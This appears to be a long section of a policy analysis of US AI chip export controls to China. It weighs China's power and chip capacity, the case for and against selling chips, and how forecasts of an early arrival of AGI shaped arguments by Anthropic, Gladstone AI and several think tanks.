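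He was right about China's advantage in construction. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has installed. In advanced economies, a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were increasingly constraining American data centres.

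So far, though, China has had far more power available than chips to use it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that its AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. The site had about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much computing capacity.

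All the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would need less than 2.5 gigawatts at the Inner Mongolia site's ratio of chips to power. China plans to add that much generating capacity every three days. Two-thirds of the planned growth is renewable and won't always run at full output, but power would still be plentiful. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need more than 36 million 910Cs at the same ratio, about 24 times the number of AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

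Cheap electricity helps China use inefficient chips, since a developer with spare power can run more of them. Power could later become a tighter limit than chips if Chinese chip production grows enormously. But through 2026, Aschenbrenner's claim described the United States better than China.

### Have the controls held China back or helped its chipmakers?

Advocates of stricter chip controls see Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argued that restrictions on chipmaking equipment had kept SMIC at 7 nanometres, and that Huawei could not make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put China's AI chip production at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. The demand for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips supports this view, because companies would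 have little reason to want them if domestic chips were plentiful and as good.

However, the Council on Foreign Relations was too cautious about Huawei's 2025 chip output. It called 800,000 chips a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. Those chips relied heavily on foreign dies and memory, so the higher figure reflects weak enforcement more than the capacity of China's own factories.

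Money also limits Chinese developers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies would therefore probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without export controls. Some might have raised and spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted.

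The opposing case is that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 86% more than a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. These figures come from the research firm IDC, via Reuters, and are cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). By July, domestic chips had more than half of the Chinese market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to rise much further.

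Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half of the year don't support his claim, although Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since.

One reason to think the controls help Huawei is that they bring it customers it would otherwise struggle to win. Epoch AI described how Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can then fix and account for in its next designs. Nvidia gained much of its software advantage by working with demanding customers in the same way. Market share is weaker evidence, because Huawei's share rises whenever Nvidia has to leave the market, even if Chinese developers end up with less compute.

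Banning sales of Nvidia chips to China increases demand for Chinese ones, while restricting exports of chipmaking machines and memory makes it harder for Chinese companies to meet that demand. Nobody can know how much China would have produced without these controls, and Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022. The sales ban probably sped up Huawei's growth, but China has so far lost much more compute than Huawei has replaced.

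That balance could change in the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuitry, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area without extreme ultraviolet machines. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, and the export controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding two layers. Epoch AI worked out an optimistic case in which China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, up to twenty times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

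## Whether a near date for AGI supports tighter chip controls

China still depends on foreign chips and memory but may need them much less in the 2030s, so the date of AGI matters to export policy. In March 2025, the International Center for Law & Economics called the debate over timelines fundamental to chip controls. One side expected transformative AI in two or three years, and the other in a decade or more.

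Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) turned this into a rule for policy. If superintelligence were close and needed chips that only the United States had, delaying China by a few years would let American companies get there first, and a blockade might make sense. If it were not close, strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market for little gain. Brookings took the second view because it thought AI progress had hit a wall. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before has since undercut that premise. But even if Brookings was wrong about the pace of AI progress, tighter controls might not work.

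### What an early date adds to the case

A ban on imports hurts a country most while it can't make the goods itself. If AGI arrives while Chinese factories still fall far short of demand, China will have to do without most of the chips it can't buy. The ban would do little harm if the factories caught up first.

People who expect AGI soon also tend to think that a small lead can grow. *America's plan to control global AI* described the reasoning that strong AI helps its owner build stronger AI, so a lead over the next couple of years might become a lasting advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applied this to chips, arguing that a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that the effect grows as models do more of the research.

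Whether a lead lasts also depends on how easily a rival can copy it. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman of Yale Law School made this point in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that the site Kritik Bakış reprinted. They described eight possible futures. In the four where China is racing for the most advanced AI, they judged chip controls as follows:

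| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten to the limits of enforceability | Useless if China has good chips of its own; buys time if China relies on theft or distillation |
| **Progress levels off** | Still valuable, if they don't hinder American sales elsewhere | Less benefit, and possibly harmful |

In Sullivan and Feldman's view, chip controls can be worth having even without superintelligence, and its arrival wouldn't guarantee that they were useful. The date of AGI determines only which row of the table applies.

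### How an early date can weaken the case

Export controls do not affect chips that China already has. New rules also take time to affect AI development, because a company may need six months to a year to buy and install chips, then more time to develop a model on them. A ban on chip sales issued at the end of 2026 would therefore have little effect on the models that Chinese laboratories train by the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner's date for AGI. New limits on chipmaking machines would take even longer to affect AI.

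*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if AI takes off soon, it is too late to change where the chips are, and if progress is gradual, the countries that use AI best will gain most, whoever makes the chips. A reader who works on chip policy objected that this left out the years in between, and thought controls mattered a great deal if AGI came before 2035. The reader argued that with ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents, even if Chinese models were just as good. The essayist later conceded that export controls would probably matter, though policies on where to build chip factories would not.

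Chips would still matter after AGI arrived, because Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers would all need them to run. A ban that came too late to affect the training of China's first AGI could still limit how many copies China ran over the following two years. Such a ban would not help if the leader became impossible to catch within a few months, so the fastest version of the intelligence explosion is the hardest to use as an argument for new chip rules.

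Enforcement may also get harder as AGI approaches. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that rapidly growing demand for AI makes controls difficult to enforce, and more valuable AI would make smuggling more profitable. The forum reader replied that controls still hurt the target country even when some goods get through. Russia kept selling oil despite sanctions, but at $15 to $20 a barrel below the benchmark price.

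People also disagree about how controls affect the risk of a reckless race. The forum essay argued that if AGI were very close, the most urgent task would be cooperating to keep it under control, and that fights over hardware would damage that cooperation. Anthropic argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate, so a wider American lead would be safer. Anthropic's argument holds only if controls produce a lead wide enough for companies to feel they can slow down.

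### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect of a ban changes over time. Suppose China has 100 units of compute. Without a ban, it adds 60 imported units every year and 40 domestic units in the first year, and domestic additions grow by 50% a year. Now suppose the United States stops all imports from the first day, nobody smuggles chips and no chips wear out.

| End of year | No ban | Ban; domestic growth stays at 50% | Ban raises growth to 75% | Ban raises growth to 100% |
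|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 140 (30% lower) | 140 (30% lower) | 140 (30% lower) |
| 3 | 470 | 290 (38% lower) | 333 (29% lower) | 380 (19% lower) |
| 5 | 928 | 628 (32% lower) | 922 (1% lower) | 1,340 (44% higher) |

If domestic growth stays at 50%, the ban has its largest effect around the third year. After six months, China's stock of compute is only 20% lower than it would have been without the ban, because China already had most of it when the ban began. After five years the gap is closing, because domestic chips make up most of what China adds. If the ban raises domestic growth to 75%, its effect almost disappears by the fifth year. At 100%, China ends up with more compute than if the United States had kept selling.

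Even the 38% gap is modest by Aschenbrenner's measure. It is about a fifth of an order of magnitude, which better algorithms would close in five months at the rate he assumed. He wanted a lead of about two years. A ban like this one would decide the contest only if a lead of a few months were enough, or if the gap kept growing once AI was doing the research.

Limits on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect. If they cut domestic growth to 20% in addition to the import ban, China's stock would still be 30% lower after one year, but 57% lower after five. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should therefore care most about chip sales, while someone who expects it in the early 2030s should care at least as much about machines.

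### The case for selling

The best-known opponents of tight controls are Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and early 2026. They first argue that no one will take a commanding lead in AI. "Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote in August 2025. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he saw five major American companies competing vigorously at the frontier and thought it far-fetched that one model would dominate, though he acknowledged that this could change.

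If no company or country pulls far ahead, reaching AGI first matters less than getting people to use AI. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that opposes the controls, cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain wealth and power more by using a new technology across their economies than by inventing it. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, called the contest "a marathon, not a sprint". The consultancy thought the winner would be the country that could innovate and spread its chips, cloud services and models around the world fastest, and that it would need a significant presence in the Chinese market.

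Huang adds that sales abroad pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead. According to the Internet Governance Project's summary of his position, he also considers controls futile because China can use its other strengths to combine and scale up the computing power it has.

Sacks's more specific argument was about dependence. According to Khawam, Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which would leave Washington with some leverage, than for a ban to push China into building its own chips. This argument also depends on timing. American Global Strategies warned that as Chinese substitutes improve, controls will hurt China less and America more, so the United States has to secure Chinese customers before Huawei does.

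All of this could hold even if AGI is near, as long as no lead in AI is decisive and selling chips slows China's own chip industry enough to outweigh the compute China gains.

### The reply from advocates of controls

Advocates of stricter controls answer that adoption also requires chips. A Chinese company needs compute to serve customers around the world, so a shortage holds back adoption of its models. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, but it thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls and stopping distillation, and that such a lead would be enormously valuable by 2028.

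Supporters of tighter controls can quote Chinese officials on whether chip sales would make China dependent on the US. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." When Washington allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. It later approved some imports of the more powerful H200 while reportedly requiring companies to buy domestic chips as well. If Beijing reserves part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington does, selling chips will not make China as dependent as Sacks hoped. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought China's reluctance to buy was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because its companies were badly short of compute.

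The United States also has leverage only over chips that China has not yet received. In the hypothetical example, if the United States sold chips for three years and then cut China off, China's stock after five years would be 13% lower than with continued sales. An immediate ban would make it 32% lower.

Khawam calculated that the administration's January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output to be higher, which makes the two amounts roughly equal, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. Even so, sales at the limit would have roughly doubled China's new supply.

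The two sides also disagree about whether controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic found little evidence that China's efforts would challenge American leadership, and pointed out that Beijing had launched its big subsidy programmes years before the controls. The Internet Governance Project noted that domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment rose from under 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The controls probably explain some of this rapid rise, but the share measures who supplies the factories, and a factory can switch to Chinese machines without making any more AI chips.

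### Whether Sacks and Huang changed their minds in 2026

Huang's statements about AGI have changed a great deal. In 2023 he said it was about five years away, according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it had been achieved, but put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote "AGI has arrived" when praising OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. He gave no definition, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted. OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February.

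Huang means something much weaker by AGI than Aschenbrenner did. He told Fridman that it meant the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Later, at the All-In Summit in September, he gave the example of a self-driving car, which is superintelligent at driving and doesn't need to make an omelette. He also described AI that improves itself as ordinary engineering that companies can test and control (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*). His policy has stayed the same, and in June he still believed that the United States could best win by being open to competing globally (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). Since he doesn't think AGI brings a decisive advantage, an earlier date for it gives him no reason to stop selling chips.

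Sacks has not publicly moved to an early date for AGI. In June he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In neither case did he say when he expects AGI.

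### The dates and production forecasts that make the argument work

If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, a new ban on chip sales would come late and would mainly affect how many AI systems China could run in 2028 and 2029. Rules on renting chips abroad suit such an early date better, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at once.

The argument for a sales ban is strongest if AGI arrives between about 2028 and the early 2030s, and if Chinese factories could not expand much faster in response to Nvidia's absence. The second condition looks likely to hold for the next two years or so, because Huawei is short of memory and more orders would not quickly increase the supply. It is less certain after that. Epoch AI's optimistic case has Huawei's output roughly doubling every year until 2030.

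The argument can hold even if China's domestic additions grow quickly. If they doubled every year in the invented example, with or without a ban, the ban would still leave China with 18% less compute after five years. The ban backfires only if it causes much of the growth, and nobody has a good measure of that share. If AGI comes after 2035, the case for banning chip sales is weak on either view, because even the forum reader who defended the controls thought China could have largely caught up in chipmaking by then.

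People who doubt that a lead of months, or even a year or two, would be decisive also gain little extra reason to support chip controls from an early date for AGI. They could still support the controls for the military and human rights reasons the Commerce Department gave in 2022.

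## Use of the argument by companies, advisers and think tanks

People can support chip controls without expecting AGI soon, so their support alone does not show that Aschenbrenner persuaded them. The reasons they gave in writing are better evidence. Four questions help to sort those documents:

- Does the document cite *Situational Awareness*?
- Does it use a dated forecast of AGI from people inside the AI companies?
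- Does it describe a race to AGI or superintelligence without giving a date?
- Does it rest on other grounds, such as China's military, human rights or smuggling?

A document can fit more than one description. A citation of the essay matters less for chip policy if it concerns another subject. The test can only find influence that appears in writing, so it can miss cases where people do not credit what they have read.

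### How the essay circulated in Washington

Ivanka Trump shared Aschenbrenner's essay on X in September 2024, less than two months before her father won his second term. That week the newsletter article *Panda vs. Eagle* said the essay had taken "the AI policy bubble by storm". The article accepted much of the essay's analysis but argued for cooperation with China, because AGI might be impossible to control and because China or Russia might attack to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance.

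A year later, Goldman reported that policymakers and national security officials had passed the essay around and that Aschenbrenner was holding private discussions with policymakers. She does not name these officials or connect the essay to a decision about chips. Her most concrete example of his influence comes from finance. In January 2025, after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine," a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares during the sell-off set off by DeepSeek's R1 model.

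Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that when he first read the essay, he expected some general or security official to read it and decide to act. By 2025 he was worried about who would act on it. The idea that America had to speed up at all costs to beat China had reached Washington when Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios were gaining influence. Aaronson said that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe this idea himself, "his essay will be used by people who do."

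But Sacks wanted to win the race by selling China more chips. The essay could therefore have strengthened the belief in Washington that the US was in an AI race without strengthening the case for chip controls.

Zweibelson (2026) also cited the essay, in his case to argue that military leaders should rethink war. His article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison between the arrival of AGI and the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs. It opens with an imagined future in which China reaches AGI in 2027, partly through theft, and the US government seizes control of OpenAI.

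### Gladstone AI's report

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI made the clearest direct use of the argument in *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025. They linked to the essay and to Ivanka Trump's post, and credited Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. They summarised his argument from growth in effective compute. They also shared his view of the stakes, writing that superintelligence would give whoever first built and controlled it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage.

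Export controls take up little more than a page of the roughly 60-page report. The Harrises wanted the government to replace blacklists with whitelists, so that suppliers could sell only to companies officials had approved, rather than to any company officials had not named. They argued that Chinese firms had used new subsidiaries and shell companies to get controlled chips from TSMC, and that the government had blacklisted only one of two SMIC factories joined by a bridge for carrying silicon wafers.

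The Harrises also asked for broader bans. Rules based on narrow technical limits still let China import large numbers of useful chips, and Chinese engineers had shown that they could combine older and mixed hardware into large training clusters. The Harrises doubted that even well-informed officials could predict every workaround.

The Harrises cited Aschenbrenner's essay to argue that superintelligence is approaching and that government needs to be involved, but their case about chips was their own. Aschenbrenner's China chapter contains no proposal for whitelists or broader bans, and the Harrises relied on SemiAnalysis for the SMIC example.

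They did consider how the arrival date of superintelligence would affect chip policy. If it arrived within about two years, they wrote, the United States would "probably have enough AI chips" at home already to train it, so expanding domestic supply would matter somewhat less. They thought denying chips to China would still matter a lot, but did not explain why in that passage.

Aschenbrenner's essay gave the Harrises a well-known public statement of views they already largely held. They had been investigating the national security implications of advanced AI since 2022, and they wrote that conversations with friends at OpenAI had persuaded them to work on the subject as early as 2020. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for the 2025 report.

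### Amodei's own case for chip controls

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument about timing but applied it directly to chips. He and Matt Pottinger appealed to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. He and Amodei forecast that by 2027 AI would probably surpass Nobel laureates in most areas of science and engineering.

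Amodei and Pottinger thought that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades after, because gains in AI would probably compound. China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy advanced American chips. They proposed giving these countries the chips only if their data centres met verifiable security standards and the operators promised not to help Chinese AI. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners.

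They disagreed with Aschenbrenner, who had argued that China's 7-nanometre chips were good enough and might soon be plentiful. They expected China to need years, if not decades, to catch up in quality and quantity, and their case for controls depended on this. They quoted the head of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, who put the lag at 10 to 15 years.

Later that month DeepSeek's R1 led some people to conclude that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied with an argument in five steps:

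1. Better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of AI by about four times a year, but companies spend the savings on training even better models.
2. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. It was cheaper, but no cheaper than this trend predicted.
3. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
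4. Several American companies would have enough chips by then, and only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too.
5. If China did get them, it could put more talent and money into military uses and might take the lead. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead, at least for a time.

He thought "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help build better ones, but he said it was unclear whether the lead would last. He said he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, but did not want to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

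Later events cast the most doubt on the fourth step. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, so DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not show that China could get millions. In 2026, however, Chinese companies rented computing capacity abroad equivalent to about a million H100s, generally without breaking the rules then in force. This supports Amodei and Pottinger's concern about foreign data centres, but it also shows that controls on physical chips alone could not achieve what Amodei expected.

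### Anthropic's submissions to the government

Anthropic took the same forecast to the White House in March 2025, in its advice on the administration's planned AI strategy. Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", its term for systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners, could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It asked the administration to:

- restrict Nvidia's H20 chip
- require high-risk countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips
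- reduce the size of orders that buyers in many countries could place without a licence, then just under 1,700 H100s or about $40 million
- give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

The submission came closest to Aschenbrenner's priorities on laboratory security. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one leading model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime", because the thief would gain what had been produced with computing power that the controls were meant to deny. It asked for faster security clearances, exchanges of information with intelligence agencies and new security standards for data centres. These requests were much milder than Aschenbrenner's demand for isolated data centres and constant monitoring of staff.

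In April, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) defended the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January to control where advanced chips went around the world. "The strategic window for export controls is now—not later," Anthropic wrote. It argued that the first nation to build powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". This is very close to Aschenbrenner's central claim, but Anthropic referred readers to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* for an explanation of powerful AI. Its evidence on chips came from SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and several think tanks. One figure, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times as high.

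Anthropic kept asking for controls after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company welcomed much of the plan but called strict export controls one of the "crucial next steps".

By May 2026 Anthropic was making a weaker claim about what the winner would gain. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expected transformative AI to have arrived by then but described an open-ended contest. In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls, and China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba offer cheap AI around the world.

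The 2026 paper also gives much more space to repression. Authoritarian governments have needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and Anthropic feared that AI could remove that limit. The paper describes facial recognition and biometric data collection in Xinjiang, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These arguments would hold even if AGI were many years away. Anthropic still wanted tight controls after it stopped promising a decisive advantage to the first nation, so its policy did not depend on that promise.

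### Whether Amodei's forecasts travelled further than the essay

The best evidence that essays predicting AGI by 2027 entered the debate on chip export controls is *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It came out on 13 January, the day the Biden administration released the diffusion rule. Gregory Allen, who directed CSIS's AI centre, began his explanation of the rule with recent progress in AI. He cited Sam Altman's forecast that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, then read out the 2027 forecast by Amodei and Pottinger. He saw the rule as a "break glass in case of emergency tool", which he believed the administration had used because it thought a transformation was only a handful of years away.

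Allen was giving his own interpretation of the rule. The Wall Street Journal article had appeared a week earlier, and companies had been objecting to the planned rule for about a month, so the article cannot have prompted the rule. The podcast shows that a leading analyst used forecasts with specific dates from the heads of AI companies to explain a chip rule to a Washington audience. But in his later Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen used a forecast of five to ten years only to explain why companies were investing so much.

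Amodei was easier to quote on chip policy than Aschenbrenner because he ran a leading AI company, wrote about chips at length and proposed specific rules. Aschenbrenner argued for AGI by 2027 in more detail, but his essay's only suggestion for a new chip rule was in the footnote on memory. Amodei's forecasts are easier to trace in the published case for chip controls, though Aschenbrenner's essay may have had more influence in private conversations.

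Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's arguments are not fully independent. While at OpenAI, Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power. Aschenbrenner's method depends on the same regularity, so Amodei's work may have influenced his. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and Aschenbrenner's former roommate, discussed the essay with him and told Goldman that it crystallised what many AI researchers already felt.

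Aschenbrenner also has family and financial ties to Anthropic. His wife is Amodei's chief of staff. When his fund needed cash in July 2026, he tried to sell $3.5 billion of its Anthropic stake, according to Roytburg. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei had asked his audience to imagine "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner" under one country's control, according to Brussels Report. Aschenbrenner had calculated that about 100 million automated researchers could run on the chips of 2027. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the circle is so small that outsiders can't easily tell who took an idea from whom.

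Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and may also leave more chips for American buyers, since demand for the best chips exceeds supply. In 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson responded to Anthropic's lobbying by saying that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Nvidia had its own interest in selling to China. Policymakers have good reason to look for forecasts and chip estimates from people with less to gain, though neither company's interest makes its argument wrong.

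### Think tanks that used the forecasts

The Institute for Progress (IFP) used insiders' forecasts most systematically. Its 2026 report responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP cited Altman's goal of a "true automated researcher" by March 2028 and Amodei's statement in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help.

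IFP wanted a longer American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated research and more leverage in talks with China. Aschenbrenner had also wanted a lead partly to leave time for safety. IFP estimated that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China and was about eight months ahead in AI capability. It calculated that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times, which would add "several months" to the lead, and that stopping distillation might add another seven months.

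IFP thought the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Eight months plus seven is 15, so the "several" months from the larger compute advantage would have to be at least nine, unless other policies helped. That is possible, but by this estimate even a tenfold improvement in the American advantage might add little time.

The institute also estimated that the United States produced 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but had access to only ten times as much. It blamed four gaps in the existing controls: approved sales, smuggling, weak enforcement of rules on foreign chip factories, and cloud services that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips. It wanted Congress and the Commerce Department to close all four.

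IFP recommended measures that it thought would be worthwhile even if automated research proved unlikely or harmless. It also noted that Anthropic's own tests showed AI progress speeding up, while Epoch AI's tests, as of August 2026, showed no change in pace.

CNAS researchers used a much looser date. *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy, Here's How He Could Protect America's AI* (Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, 2025) attributed to researchers "the possibility of human-level AI within the next decade" and combined it with China's heavy investment, evasion of export controls and theft of AI secrets. A ten-year forecast adds some urgency but does not support the claim that the next two years will decide everything.

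*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, opens by citing a US commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. It then turns to Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" and the growing restrictions on chips. The paper treats AGI as the reason the race matters, but does not say when the race would end or rely on timing in its argument.

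These documents used RAND's work mainly as technical evidence. Anthropic and IFP each cited it on a point that does not depend on when AGI arrives. Anthropic cited a 2025 commentary by Lin and Heim of RAND on the A100 chips that DeepSeek had bought before controls covered them. IFP cited RAND's estimate that a highly secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, and up to $345 million at full scale.

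### Arguments that do not need AGI

Much of the dispute over the diffusion rule was about trade and alliances. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued that the rule would lower demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing systems without them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries facing limits would gradually move away from American technology and that the rule might push them towards open-source AI, where China was becoming influential.

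The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted a strong but simpler successor to the rule. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, IAPS proposed steering the global distribution of American chips to preserve the US lead, and imposing strict import limits on countries that failed to uphold American controls. It thought technology that verifies a chip's location could make enforcement easier and more effective.

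Conservative groups also had reasons that did not involve AGI. Turkel's report for the Hudson Institute, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, began with Trump's description of DeepSeek as a "wake-up call", introducing the subject through China's visible progress rather than a forecast.

The most important example is a letter to congressional leaders dated 17 June 2026. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 people asked Congress to add five measures to the annual defence bill. They included staff of the Heritage Foundation, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the Council on Foreign Relations, though the letter gave affiliations for identification only. They wanted Congress to:

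1. review exports of advanced AI chips in the same way as foreign military sales
2. stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through cloud services
3. require location verification for advanced chips and reports of possible smuggling
4. bring allied controls on older lithography machines into line with American ones
5. punish companies that distil American models without permission.

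The letter's signatories argued that the Chinese military wanted AI for drone warfare, psychological operations and countering missile defences. They wrote that the United States should not export "capabilities that adversaries could leverage to kill Americans". They also cited censorship and surveillance in China, and reports that restricted American chips had turned up in Chinese military systems. They used the word "race" to mean competition in AI generally, with no end point or date, and did not mention AGI, superintelligence or Aschenbrenner's essay.

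### The results side by side

| Document | AGI forecast and its source | Main reasons given on chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *America's Superintelligence Project*, 2025 | Possibly this decade; the essay and laboratory staff | Shell companies and gaps in the rules | Cites the essay, but not for its chip proposals |
| Amodei and Pottinger, 2025 | 2027; their own | A lead that compounds; evasion through third countries | Dated insider forecast |
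| Amodei, January 2025 | 2026–2027; his own | Keeping China from getting millions of chips | Dated insider forecast |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or 2027; its own | Preserving the American lead; smuggling | Dated insider forecast |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | By 2027; its own | Decisive advantage; smuggling | Dated insider forecast |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | By 2028; its own | Repression, military use and a longer lead | Dated insider forecast and other grounds |
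| CSIS podcast, 2025 | 2027 or within Trump's term; Amodei and Altman | Reaching AGI before China; smuggling | Dated insider forecast |
| IFP, 2026 | About 2027–2028; Altman and Amodei | Time to manage risks; leverage over China | Dated insider forecast |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | Within a decade; unnamed researchers | Evasion of controls | Loose date, not credited to insiders |
| GovAI | No date | American dominance in AI | Race without a date |
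| IAPS | None | Preserving the American lead; enforcement | Other grounds |
| Brookings and CSIS on the diffusion rule | None | Lost sales and drifting partners, as objections | Other grounds |
| Turkel | None | DeepSeek and China's progress | Other grounds |
| FDD Action letter, 2026 | None | Military use, repression and smuggling | Other grounds |

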